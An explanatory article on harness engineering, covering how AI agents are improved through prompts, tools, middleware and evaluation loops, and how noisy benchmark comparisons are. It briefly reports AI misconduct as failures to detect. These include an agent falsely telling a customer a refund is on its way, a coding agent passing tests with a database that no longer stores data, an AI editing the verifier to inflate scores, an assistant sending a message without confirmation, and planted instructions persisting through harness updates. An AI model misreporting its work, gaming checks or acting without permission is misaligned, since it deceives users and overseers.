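# Improving AI agents by changing the system around the model

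## What is being improved when the model stays fixed?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. It reads a request, calls software, for example to query a database, then reads the result and repeats the process as needed. A language model only turns text into text, so other software has to run the calls, return the results and end the process. That software, together with its instructions, tool definitions and stored notes, is the agent's *harness* (many papers call it a scaffold). The *environment* is what the agent acts on and in, including files, services, permissions and computing resources. A team can try to improve an agent by retraining the model, which changes its *weights*, the billions of numbers set during training. It can also leave the weights fixed and change the harness or the environment, using test results to decide which changes to keep.

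The practice is older than its current name, "harness engineering". In 2023 Reflexion had agents write a critique of a failed attempt and read it before trying again, and DSPy let a program tune the prompts in a chain of model calls. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) classifies DSPy as a harness optimization method that edits only prompts. SWE-agent followed in 2024 with file-viewing and editing commands designed for a model to use. Early in 2026 a series of posts from OpenAI, Anthropic and LangChain made the topic popular, according to the project page *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026). Fowler (2026) recalled in *Fragments* that nobody at a software retreat early in the year had heard of harness engineering, but the next retreat had a whole session on it.

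### One failed refund and four ways to fix it

Suppose a customer writes to a shop's support agent that a kettle arrived broken and asks for the $80 back. The shop's rule is to check the customer's identity, issue the refund, then send a confirmation. The agent looks up the order and calls the refund tool without checking identity. The tool returns only "error 403" and no refund is issued, but the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way.

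Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, outlines a test for this kind of case. It checks the shop's records for a processed refund and a resolved ticket. It also checks that the agent called the identity, refund and confirmation tools, and a second model grades the tone of the replies. The guide uses "outcome" only for the final state of the environment, so a message telling the customer about a refund does not count as a successful outcome if the records show no refund.

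An engineer could fix the failure by instructing the model to verify identity before any refund and never to confirm a refund without a refund number. This takes minutes, but it works only when the model follows the instruction.

Changing the tool is another way to address the same problem. Instead of "error 403", the refund tool could return "refused: identity not verified, run the identity check first", which gives the model the missing information when it needs it. A stricter version would run the identity check inside the refund tool, so the model could not skip the check by calling tools in the wrong order.

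The shop could also change the environment and leave the agent's text and code as they are. A customer who has logged in to the website has already proved their identity, so the login system could pass that status to the payment service, which would then accept the agent's first call.

The team could instead train the model. It would run the agent through many refund conversations, score each one, and adjust the weights until the sequence of check, refund and confirmation became more likely. No line of text would record what the model learned, and the new weights might also change its behavior on tasks unrelated to refunds.

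### Attempts, records and scores

A *rollout* is one complete attempt by the agent at one task. A *trace* is the full record of a rollout, including every model output, tool call, result and error, and is where an engineer would find the 403. A *verifier* is the program or procedure that scores the rollout.

Model outputs vary from run to run, so an agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *pass@1* is the average success rate of a single attempt, which teams often estimate by running each task several times. *pass@k* is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in *k* attempts, and *pass^k* measures how often all *k* attempts succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task three times in four, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, while the chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about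 42%. Anthropic recommends *pass^k* for customer-facing agents.

The *search set* contains the tasks whose results guide changes to the harness, and the *held-out set* contains tasks that the team uses only to measure the result. Without a held-out set, an engineer who tunes an agent on fifty complaints may end up with rules that fit only those fifty. *AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does not split its benchmark of coding tasks at random, but places each software project entirely in one set, so that a harness cannot gain held-out points by exploiting quirks of projects in the search set.

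### The parts an engineer can edit

In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a coding agent whose harness has seven types of component, each stored in its own files. The same seven types would work for the support agent.

| Component | What it holds | A change that bears on the refund |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions for every task | "Verify identity before any refund" |
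| Tool description | Text explaining what a tool does and what inputs it needs | A note that refunds require a verified customer |
| Tool implementation | The code that runs when the model calls the tool | A readable reason in place of "error 403" |
| Middleware | Code that runs between the model's steps | A block on the closing message until a refund record exists |
| Skill | A written procedure that the agent loads when a task needs it | A guide to complaints about damaged goods |
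| Sub-agent configuration | Settings for helper agents that take over part of the work | A helper that only checks refund policy |
| Long-term memory | Notes that persist from one task to the next | "A 403 from payments means identity is unverified" |

Separate files make it possible to match each edit to a change in the score, and to undo that edit alone. Lin and colleagues let an AI do the editing but prevent it from changing the verifier or the model's settings. Otherwise the AI could raise the score without improving the harness, by disabling the verifier, swapping in another model or allowing more reasoning per task.

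Other groups draw the boundary elsewhere. Park and colleagues edit only prompts, tools and middleware, and leave memory out because their tasks do not depend on one another. They also separate edits that change what the agent can do, such as a new tool, from edits that only steer its choices, such as a reworded instruction. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system in which an AI rewrites the harness, defines a harness more narrowly as the code that determines what to store, retrieve and show to the model. When two papers both report a gain "from the harness", the gains may therefore come from changes to quite different amounts of software.

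### The objective, and why it has no gradient

The goal that Lee and colleagues set takes two short lines of notation:

$$J(M, H) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(\tau, x) \,\right]$$

$$H^* = \arg\max_{H} J(M, H)$$

Here *M* is the fixed model, *H* is a candidate harness, and *x* is a task from the range that the agent has to handle. Running the model under the harness on that task produces a trace τ, which varies from run to run. The verifier gives the trace a reward *r*, for instance 1 for a correct refund and 0 otherwise. The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over tasks and runs, so *J*(*M*, *H*) is the model's average reward under that harness. Of all possible harnesses, *H*\* is the one that makes this average largest.

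Nobody can compute that average exactly. *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from 256 tasks with one rollout each. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about three percentage points, so small differences between candidates are weak evidence that one is better.

Kim and colleagues also put harness search and training in the same formula, writing expected reward as *J*(θ, *h*), where θ is the weights and *h* is the harness. Harness search looks for a better *h* while θ stays fixed, whereas reinforcement learning, the usual way to train agents on outcomes, adjusts θ while *h* stays fixed. The training program runs the agent, scores the rollouts, and calculates the *gradient*, which is the set of directions in which to change each weight to make the better-scoring outputs more probable. It then moves all the weights slightly in those directions and repeats. The verifier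 can be a crude yes-or-no test and the harness can be any program, because the training program differentiates only the probabilities the model assigned to its own output.

A harness has no gradient. The instruction to verify identity is either in the prompt or absent, with no slope to calculate between the two. Park and colleagues describe harness parameters as "textual, executable, and non-differentiable", and point out that a failed rollout does not show what to change, because the cause may lie in the prompt, a tool's interface, its code, the middleware or the main loop. In their method, an AI reads the trace, guesses at a cause, edits the harness to address it, and runs the same tasks again. If the score rises, the edited harness is then tested on a separate set of tasks. Each test requires full runs of the agent, and *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that an exact solution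 would mean searching a very high-dimensional discrete space.

Small edits can also have large effects. Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *JoMoHa*, describe a harness for simulated household chores in which one line of code looked up the last action under the wrong name. As a result, the harness did not register that a sponge was already clean, and it kept directing the model to find and clean it again until the attempt hit its 50-turn limit. Without that harness, the same model finished the task in 14 turns.

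Either the model or the harness can limit how much improving the other helps. In Kim and colleagues' experiments on search-based questions, harness search alone matched the best result from weight training and used far fewer rollouts. On mathematics, harness search achieved almost nothing until after a small weight update.

### Crediting a score to the model or the harness

Agent leaderboards usually list scores by model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that each score belongs to a model and a harness together, written *B*(*M*, *H*) for the score of model *M* under harness *H*. It also argues that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, scores often vary as much with the harness as with the model, or more. In one of its examples, from the software repair benchmark SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored between 41.0%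 and 45.9% under one standard harness, while one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, rose from 45.9% to 55.4% when it ran in Claude Code.

Their explanation is that the model sees only the *context*, the text that the harness assembles at each step, and carries nothing forward except what the harness puts back. They argue that a better model makes fewer mistakes, but that the harness determines the response to a mistake. That seems too strong, because a better model might well guess what "error 403" means and go back to check the customer's identity with no change to the harness.

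They also ran a controlled experiment on 100 software repair tasks, running each combination of model and harness twice. The minimal harness kept the whole history and never retried failed tool calls. The improved harness compressed the history and retried failed calls, and the full harness added self-checks, detection of repeated actions and rollback. The scores are pass@1, in percent.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
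|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. The average variance across harnesses was 7.8 times that across models. In six of nine comparisons, two models swapped ranks when the harness changed.

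The direction of this result looks solid, but the size of the ratio depends heavily on the study design. Zhang and colleagues chose models that scored within a point of each other on a public leaderboard and harnesses that were deliberately different, including a minimal one. They do not claim that the ratio is universal. The reversals are weaker evidence than the count suggests, because three of the six depend on a gap of half a point, which is one rollout in 200. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found similar reversals among three models on retail support tasks, but with only 15 tasks and one attempt at each.

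Larger datasets, however, suggest that the model affects performance more than the harness does. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) applied methods from educational testing to public leaderboard results. Among runs where models and harnesses overlap enough to separate their effects, the model accounted for 81% to 91% of the variation in ability, the harness for 5% to 14%, and the particular pairing for the remaining 4% to 5%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three models in three publicly available harnesses on 642 tasks. Switching harness changed two models' scores by less than two points and the third's by 7.5, whereas switching model within a harness changed the score by 6 to 12.5 points. The harness had more effect on cost. One model used twice as many tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) per solved task in one harness as in another.

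These findings conflict less than they appear to. Shares of variance depend on the sample, and Bulut's mixes weak and strong models, a case that Zhang and colleagues exclude from their claim. Its runs are also voluntary submissions from teams that chose model and harness together, so the shares are not causal effects. In the experiment by Dan and colleagues, two of the models already solved over 95% of the tasks, so a better harness could add little. A plausible reading is that moving from a bare harness to a competent one helps a lot, but the choice between two competent ones often matters less than the choice of model.

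Customers only ever use the model and harness together, so one could fairly object that dividing the credit between them is artificial. Zhang and colleagues accept this objection for deployment, but not for comparisons between models. To compare models, they ask for either a single harness across all models or a grid of at least two models by two harnesses, with the tasks, scoring and stopping rules held constant. *MedicalHarness* (2026) uses such a grid on medical tasks and separately reports the effects of the model, the harness and their interaction, as well as run-to-run variation.

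The same logic applies within one company. Suppose the shop installs a new model in the same week that it rewrites the refund tool, and correct refunds rise from 60% to 80%. To find out which change caused the gain, the team has to run the old model with the new tool and the new model with the old tool. If the old model with the new tool reaches 78%, most of the gain came from the tool. If each change alone leaves the rate near 60%, the gain comes from the combination and can't be meaningfully divided between model and harness.

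## Where does the outcome signal come from, and how far can it be trusted?

To find out whether a new refund tool helped, the shop has to count correct refunds, so a person or program has to decide which ones were correct. That judgment can come from six sources.

| Source | What it measures | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written test cases | Behavior the team already knows it wants | Requests nobody on the team imagined | Staff time for every case |
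| Programmatic verifiers | Facts that code can check, such as a refund record | Tone, and valid solutions the programmer did not foresee | Writing and debugging the check, after which each use is cheap |
| Model judges | Qualities that need reading, such as a clear explanation | Errors that the judge shares with the agent | A model call per grade, plus human grading to calibrate it |
| Production traces | What the agent did with real requests | Whether the result was right, until someone labels it | Storage, privacy controls and reading time |
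| User corrections | Failures that a customer noticed | Customers who left silently, or who gained from the error | Little to collect, but a customer has already met the failure |
| Live comparisons between versions | The effect on real customers | The reason for a difference, and rare failures | Exposing some customers to the worse version |

### Checks by code, by model and in live use

Code is the cheapest and most repeatable grader, but it can fail a good result or pass a bad one. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, and the test recorded a failure. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells a case in which a coding agent made a simple database about six times faster and passed every test, but the database no longer stored data.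 The test values followed a pattern, so the agent's code calculated each answer on request.

Sometimes the task itself is flawed. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, found tasks that asked for a script without giving a file path, even though the tests required the script to be at a particular path. Anthropic advises writing a reference solution for each task to prove that it is solvable, and suspecting the task if a strong model never passes it in many attempts.

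Model judges handle what code can't, such as whether the support agent explained a refusal politely. Their errors can distort a comparison between two harnesses. Suppose a judge passes a share *s* of good replies and a share *f* of bad ones, and the true share of good replies is *q*. The judge's pass rate is then

$$\text{observed} = s\,q + f\,(1-q)$$

If the judge passes 95% of good replies (*s*) and 20% of bad ones (*f*), it reports a true success rate of 60% as 65% and a true rate of 70% as 72.5%, so a ten-point gain appears as 7.5 points. The distortion is worse if a new prompt makes bad replies sound more confident and the judge starts to pass 40% of them. The observed rate then rises from 65% to 73% although the replies are no better. To detect this, people have to grade samples of the replies the judge graded, from both before and after the change, and re-estimate *s* and *f*.

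Google's *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent* describes a judge that writes criteria for each conversation, checks the trace against them and takes a majority vote over several samples. Voting reduces random variation between verdicts, but it would not remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for confident wording. Google does not treat the judge's verdicts as ground truth, and it keeps the judge separate from the AI that proposes changes because an optimizer that grades itself learns to game the score.

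User reactions are closer to what the shop cares about. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes how the video-editing company Descript replays real user projects to test a new model. The replay measures quality, cost, speed and errors in under six hours. Descript also uses signals of user dissatisfaction to guide further development.

A live comparison sends some customers to the old version and some to the new one. This measures real use directly instead of relying on test cases that may not resemble it, but it needs a lot of traffic. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct refunds from 80% to 82%, at the usual 5% significance level, the shop would need about 6,000 conversations per version. A rise from 80% to 90% would need only about 200. Small shops can therefore use live comparisons to confirm large improvements, but rarely small ones.

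### From a failed conversation to a test case

A tutorial from NVIDIA (2026) follows one failure through this process. The agent is an office assistant at a fictional company, with access to its chat, email, files and tickets. A user asked it to "draft a message with project updates". It wrote the draft but also called the `send_message` tool without the user's confirmation. NeMo Compass, an NVIDIA program, reads the stored traces, ranks the recurring problems, and lists the identifiers of the traces that show each one. A coding agent then uses a second program, NeMo Eval Author, to write a test for the problem. The engineer edits the assistant's instructions and compares results on development and held-out tasks.

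Such a test needs a copy of the starting state, the user's original request, and a verifier that fails the run if the assistant calls `send_message` before the user has confirmed. It also needs a second test in which the user does ask the assistant to send the message, because an assistant that never sent anything would always pass the first. Anthropic recommends testing both cases where a behavior should occur and cases where it should not.

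LangChain, which makes software for building agents, has published a fuller procedure in *Better Harness* (Trivedy, 2026), roughly as follows.

1. The team collects test cases. It writes some by hand, adapts others from public datasets, and takes the rest from production traces and from failures that its own staff report. Trivedy especially values traces in which a user corrected the agent, presumably because the correction also shows what the agent should have done.
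2. It tags each case with the behavior at issue, such as "tool selection". Tags let the team run only the relevant cases, which saves money.
3. It splits every category between a search set and a held-out set, so that both contain the same kinds of behavior.
4. It runs the unchanged harness on both sets to get a baseline.
5. An AI reads the traces of failures and makes one change. A prompt edit and a tool edit can count as one change if neither works without the other.
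6. The loop checks that the change fixes failing cases and looks for regressions, meaning tasks that worked before the change and fail after it. If there are any, the AI sees them and tries to repair them in the next round without losing the gain.
7. A person reviews the result, looking especially for instructions that fit only the search set and waste tokens everywhere else.

LangChain tried the procedure with two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5, on a small sample of its own tests. Both models had been asking for information that users had already given, and the loop added the instruction "Do not ask for details the user already supplied." Trivedy reports that redundant questions about the schedule then stopped causing failures in tests on recurring tasks. Passing tests stay in the suite to catch later regressions until the team judges them no longer useful.

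A team does not need many cases to start. Anthropic suggests 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures, because early changes tend to have large effects. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* starts with five recorded runs of a financial analysis agent and turns comments from people and a model into tests that the team can rerun.

LangChain and NVIDIA both sell tools for this work, so their reported gains deserve some caution. LangChain's LangSmith stores the traces that Better-Harness reads, and the NVIDIA tutorial runs on NVIDIA's own software and model service, though the procedure would work with any logging system. In an engineering example with the software company Dassault Systèmes, NVIDIA reports that malformed tool calls fell from 142 to zero and that the overall score rose by 28% in relative terms. The fall in malformed calls is unlikely to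 be luck, but the rise in the overall score could be partly luck because it comes from only six scenarios.

### From a score to a cause

If the support agent completes 60% of refunds, that score doesn't show why the rest failed. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) describe teams that see a benchmark score move by a few points without knowing why. They recommend adding small behavioral tests that each check one observable action, such as whether the agent ran the validator after editing a build file. For complex tasks, they advise against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, since the agent may take an unexpected but correct route.

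A trace can show why a run failed, because it contains the call that went wrong and the text the model had seen by then. Lee and colleagues tested how much traces add to scores when an AI rewrites the harness. But one mistake often leads to others. *Root Cause Analysis*, from the agent framework Strands Agents, labels each error in a trace as a primary failure, a consequence of one, or a further effect of that consequence. In the refund conversation, the skipped identity check is the primary failure and error 403 is its consequence. The false promise to the customer is arguably a second primary failure rather than a further effect, because an agent that promises money after a 403 would probably do the same during a payment service outage, and moving the identity check into the refund tool would not prevent that.

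Several groups have automated the search for the decisive step. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) compares a failed trace with a reference trace for the same task and takes the first point where the actions differ as the root cause. This is a sensible guess, but an early difference can be harmless if the task can be done well in two ways. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) marked the critical step and the type of failure by hand in 115 failed runs, which can be used to test automatic methods. Microsoft reports in *Systematic debugging for AI agents* that its own method locates the critical step 23.6 percentage points more accurately than earlier methods based on prompting a model.

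Once the team knows what caused each failure, it can sort the failures by cause. Langfuse's *Error analysis*, from another vendor of tracing software, recommends that people read traces and describe each problem in their own words before settling on categories, then count how often each category occurs. Suppose the shop reads 40 failed refund conversations. In 18 the agent skipped the identity check, in 12 it misapplied the policy on damaged goods, in 6 the payment service timed out, and in 4 the agent was right and the verifier was wrong. These problems call for repairs to the tool, the policy text, the environment and the verifier, respectively, and a longer system prompt would fix at most two of them. *Model or Harness* classifies 41 kinds of failure in detail. It assigns each to a link between two components, such as the model and its tools, and to the side of the link that needs the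 repair.

An AI can help with the grouping if the method is right. The testing company Atla reports in *What works (and what doesn’t) when automating error analysis* that it got vague categories when it put all the notes into one prompt and asked for themes. It got specific ones when it converted each note into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then grouped nearby notes. *HarnessEvolve* also groups errors in a way that preserves rare patterns. This matters because frequency is a poor guide to harm, and one refund to the wrong person could cost the shop more than a dozen clumsy apologies.

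### How large is the noise?

Terminal-Bench 2 has 89 tasks. If an agent attempts each one once and passes 70%, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{89}} \approx 0.049$$

or 4.9 percentage points. The agent's true success rate on tasks of this kind could plausibly lie anywhere from 60% to 80%. For the difference between two versions, each tested on its own sample of 89 tasks, the standard error is about 6.9 points, so an apparent gain of five points is very weak evidence.

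Two kinds of luck contribute to this figure. The benchmark may happen to contain easy or hard tasks, and results on the same task vary from run to run. Running both versions on the same tasks removes most of the first kind, because a hard task is usually hard for both. The comparison then depends only on the tasks where the results differ. If the new version passes *b* tasks that the old one failed, and fails *c* tasks that the old one passed, the standard error of the difference is

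$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

Suppose a new harness solves ten of the 89 tasks that the old one failed, and fails four that the old one solved. Its score rises by 6.7 points, with a standard error of 4.1 points when the results are paired by task, compared with 6.6 when they aren't. But if each of the 14 changed results were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 18% of the time.

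Running each task *k* times divides the variance due to differences between runs by *k*, so five attempts cut that part of the standard error by more than half. Repeats can't make up for a narrow set of tasks, because five attempts at one refund request still test only that request. Park and colleagues ran finished harnesses three times each on 112 simulated assistant tasks. Two of the harnesses, both produced by Meta-Harness, had standard deviations of 5.2 and 2.2 points between runs. The machines running the tasks can also add noise, for example when a container runs out of memory during a correct attempt.

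A small change in the total score can also hide a real fix. In July 2026 NVIDIA tuned a LangChain harness for its Nemotron 3 Ultra model, and the score rose only from 94 to 96 out of 127, well within noise. But the change targeted three failing tests in which the model stopped reading a long file after the first page, and all three passed afterwards. NVIDIA's loop confirmed fixes over multiple runs before rerunning the full suite. LangChain similarly keeps a change only if the improvement repeats across trials and nothing else regresses.

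Repeated runs also help with diagnosis. *HarnessPro* (2026) runs each harness several times on every task and has an AI read all the traces for a task together, so that one unlucky run does not determine the next edit.

### The eight-harness comparison

One widely repeated figure shows why these calculations matter. In *8 Best AI Agent Harnesses in 2026*, Dash (2026) ran the model Kimi K3 in eight harnesses on the same 25 business tasks, with one scored attempt at each. The best harness, Oh My Pi, passed 22 tasks (88%), and the worst, Codex, passed 17 (68%). In *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026*, Zaninotto (2026) calls the spread "about the only thing anyone has properly measured".

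The test was careful in many ways, but its weak point is the small sample. The model, provider and instructions were the same throughout, and automated checks examined the final state of each application. Composio, which published the comparison, supplied the tools, but all eight harnesses used the same ones.

If the two results came from separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 12 points, and the 20-point gap would be 1.7 standard errors. But both harnesses ran the same tasks, so a paired test is possible. All eight harnesses passed 12 tasks, all eight failed three, and results were mixed on the other ten. Oh My Pi passed all ten and Codex passed five, so the whole gap comes from five tasks that only Oh My Pi passed. If each of those five had been a coin toss, one harness or the other would have won them all one time in 16, which is suggestive but just short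 of the usual one-in-20 standard.

Even one in 16 overstates the evidence, because nobody chose these two harnesses in advance. They are the most extreme of the 28 possible pairs among eight harnesses. If all eight were equally good, and the ten mixed tasks were as unpredictable as they appear, the best and worst would still differ by about four tasks on average, or 16 points. Cochran's Q, a standard test for comparing several systems on the same tasks, gives a *p*-value of about 0.17, so equal harnesses would produce differences at least this large about one time in six.

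The test does not establish that the harness changed Kimi K3's success rate, nor does it show that the harnesses are equal. Dash states that each harness had only one attempt per task and that small differences should be interpreted cautiously. Repeating the ten mixed tasks ten times each in the best and worst harness would take 200 runs, as many as the original comparison, and would largely settle the question for those tasks.

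Other comparisons give mixed results. imec, a Belgian research institute, ran two models in Codex, Claude Code and Pi on 64 tasks, and all six combinations solved between 44% and 52%. DeepakNess' *Pi agent is just better* relays another test of eight harnesses, on 30 tasks. Pi came first in that test, which used DeepSeek V4 Flash as the model, but had tied for fifth when the model was Kimi K3. Harness-Bench, a much larger study summarized in Greyling's *Agent = Model + Harness*, gives stronger evidence that the harness affects results. Over 5,194 runs on 106 tasks with eight models, the average scores of six harnesses ranged from 52.4 to 76.2, a gap that is very unlikely to be sampling noise.

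### Improving a harness without reference answers

Production traces are plentiful, but most are not labeled as successes or failures. *Evolving Agents in the Dark* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Retrospective Harness Optimization (RHO), a method that needs no labels. It uses the agent's own preferences between attempts instead of a verifier. The same model, GPT-5.5 running in Codex, attempts the tasks, diagnoses the failures, edits the harness and compares the results.

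RHO begins by choosing ten past tasks that are difficult and varied. The model rates each task's difficulty and describes in general terms what tends to go wrong, and the program measures how similar the descriptions are. For two tasks with difficulty weights *a* and *b* and similarity *s*, the selection score is *a*²*b*²(1 − *s*²). The score is high for two hard tasks with little in common, and zero if their descriptions match exactly. The full method extends this score to sets of ten.

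The agent then attempts each of the ten tasks three more times. The model looks for mistakes within each attempt, which Pan and colleagues call self-validation, and for important disagreements between the three attempts at each task, which they call self-consistency. Three separate editing runs turn these diagnoses into three candidate harnesses. The agent tries the ten tasks again under each candidate, and the model scores every new attempt against one from the original harness, from −10 to +10. RHO adopts the candidate with the highest average score only if that average is above zero.

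Pan and colleagues tested the result on held-out tasks. The standard errors in this table treat the before and after results as independent. A paired calculation would probably give smaller standard errors.

| Benchmark | Held-out tasks | Before | After | Gain, in points | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 100 | 59% | 78% | 19 | 6.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command line) | 59 | 71% | 76% | 5 | 8.1 |
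| GAIA-2 (simulated office work) | 100 | 29% | 37% | 8 | 6.6 |

Only the gain on SWE-Bench Pro clearly exceeds the noise. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2 amounts to three tasks.

RHO also did well against a method that uses labels. Meta-Harness, which scores its candidates with the benchmark's own tests, reached 62% on SWE-Bench Pro after one round and 80% after ten. Pan and colleagues say the single round matches RHO's budget, but it used 41 agent runs, while RHO used 103. The ten-round version used 320 runs and solved two more tasks out of 100 than RHO.

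The preference step seems to have contributed little. Pan and colleagues tested all three candidates on the held-out tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, the candidate RHO chose scored 78%, slightly below the average of 79% for the three. On the other two benchmarks, the chosen candidate beat the average by two and three points, again within noise. Most of the benefit apparently came from the diagnoses. The SWE-Bench Pro score fell to 56%, below the original harness, without the comparison between attempts, and to 60% when the editor received raw traces with no diagnosis.

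Another doubt about the 19-point gain is that some of it may come from looking up solutions. The new harness instructs the agent to search the project's history, including upstream commits, for an existing fix before writing its own. This is good practice for a working engineer, but on a benchmark of past repairs it could lead the agent to the official answer.

A model's preferences can miss errors that all its attempts share. If the model misunderstands the refund policy, all three attempts may issue the same wrong refund, and comparing them won't reveal the mistake. Individual comparisons are also noisy, so *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement*, which also relies on a model's preference between two outputs, accumulates comparisons over several rounds. In a later outside test, *Federation over Harness* (2026) found that RHO could improve a harness over several rounds without validation data,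 but that it required a lot of compute because each round discards two of the three candidates.

RHO also has to repeat past tasks, so it suits environments that a team can reset. The shop could replay refunds against a copy of its database but not against its customers' bank accounts. Pan and colleagues also warn that if an attacker planted instructions in a past conversation, an update based on that trace could make the bad behavior permanent. They recommend full logs and human approval for sensitive changes to the harness.

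## Which changes to tools, context and control flow have raised success?

Engineers improved harnesses by hand well before methods such as RHO automated the work. They can change the tools the agent calls, the context the model sees at each step, or the control flow, meaning the order of steps and the rules for when the agent may stop. The most informative experiments change only one part of the harness. Many published gains come from several changes made at once, so it is hard to know which ones mattered.

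### Commands designed for a model

Early coding agents usually worked through the shell, the text command line programmers use to control a computer. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) found that the model GPT-4 Turbo used the shell badly. To change a few lines, the model had to rewrite the whole file or write an awkward substitution command, and neither method showed the edited file. To find the right file, it listed one directory after another or ran searches that returned many irrelevant lines.

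The model received a small set of new commands. The file viewer shows 100 numbered lines at a time, along with the number of lines above and below them. The edit command replaces a range of lines and displays the result. It also runs a linter, a program that detects syntax errors. If an edit would introduce a syntax error, the command discards the edit and shows the model the error. A search with more than 50 matches returns only a suggestion to use a more specific query.

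With these commands, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of 300 repair tasks from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark, compared with 11.0% with the shell alone. Yang and colleagues then ran ablations, which remove or alter one part of a design at a time.

| Change from the full design | Tasks solved | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | |
| No edit command | 10.3% | −7.7 |
| Search shows one match at a time | 12.0% | −6.0 |
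| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% | −5.3 |
| Viewer shows only 30 lines | 14.3% | −3.7 |
| No linter | 15.0% | −3.0 |
| Context keeps all past results in full, not just the last five | 15.0% | −3.0 |
| No search commands | 15.7% | −2.3 |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% | −1.7 |

Agents did worse with the search that showed one match at a time than with no search commands at all. Human programmers use this kind of search comfortably, but the agents tended to step through every match, which could exhaust their budget or context. The linter helps because editing errors tend to lead to more errors. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failed edit the chance fell to 57.2%.

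Some rows of the table are weak evidence. A three-point difference on 300 tasks is nine tasks, or about one standard error if the two runs are independent, so the results for the linter and the history could be chance. The drop without the edit command is larger, at about 2.7 standard errors. All of these scores are old, and a newer model might not need the same help.

### Rewriting tools with test results

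Yang and colleagues developed their design by reading traces and testing settings on development tasks. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* (September 2025) describes a similar process in which an AI does much of the rewriting.

The team first writes dozens of realistic tasks with answers that a program or a model can check. In a good task, for example, a customer reports three charges for a single purchase, and the agent has to find the relevant log entries and work out whether other customers had the same problem. A weak version would tell the agent exactly which log search to run. A simple loop then runs every task, and the model writes its reasoning and its feedback on the tools before each call. The engineers paste the transcripts into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which rewrites the tools' names, descriptions and code. Finally, the team tests the new tools on held-out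 tasks. Anthropic did this with its internal tools for Slack and Asana, and reports gains on those tasks even over tools its researchers had written.

The fixes are often small. Claude kept adding "2025" to its web searches, which biased the results, until Anthropic improved the tool's description. Replacing long random identifiers with readable names made Claude's lookups more precise. Anthropic gave a Slack tool a "concise" setting that leaves out technical identifiers, which cut one response from 206 tokens to 72. Claude Code limits tool responses to 25,000 tokens by default.

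Under the same advice, the refund agent would have one tool that returns a customer's recent orders, payments and notes, instead of three separate lookups. An input named `user` would become `user_id` so that the model doesn't enter a name. Anthropic also recommends error messages that make the model's next step clear, like the shop's "refused: identity not verified".

Anthropic does not measure these repairs separately, so it is unclear which ones produced the gains. Even putting a service's name at the start rather than the end of a tool's name affected its test results, and the effect differed between models. That is a good reason to copy the testing routine rather than the particular names.

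### When fewer tools work better

Tool descriptions normally sit in the context from the start. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that tool definitions and results can take up more than 50,000 tokens before the agent reads a request. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites an example in which 58 tools used about 55,000 tokens, nearly 1,000 each. It also reports that accuracy fell by 10 to 16 points when a model saw 100 candidates instead of 10, even though the right one was almost always among them.

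Tools with overlapping uses are harder to choose between. Suppose the shop's agent has a tool called `refund_order`, which returns the full price of an order, and another called `refund_payment`, which reverses a single charge. A request for "the $80 back" fits both, so the model may pick the wrong tool or enter an order number where the tool expects a payment number. Large systems often run a search first and show the model only the tools that seem relevant. Near-duplicates, such as two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions, can then push the right tool out of the search results, according to *Beyond Static Tools* (2026), a paper on scientific problem solving. In some of the paper's configurations, growing the library from 100 to 500 tools lowered accuracy. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites two earlier studies that found lower accuracy with larger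 catalogs or more similar tools.

GitHub's Copilot agent in the code editor VS Code had about 40 built-in tools. With all of them available, the agent ignored explicit instructions, used tools incorrectly and made unnecessary calls. GitHub kept 13 core tools in view and put the rest into four groups that the model can open when needed. GitHub reports that this raised the share of solved tasks by two to five percentage points on benchmarks including SWE-Lancer, with both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a live comparison, the smaller set also cut response time by an average of 400 milliseconds. GitHub gives no task counts or error margins, so a two-point gain could easily be noise.

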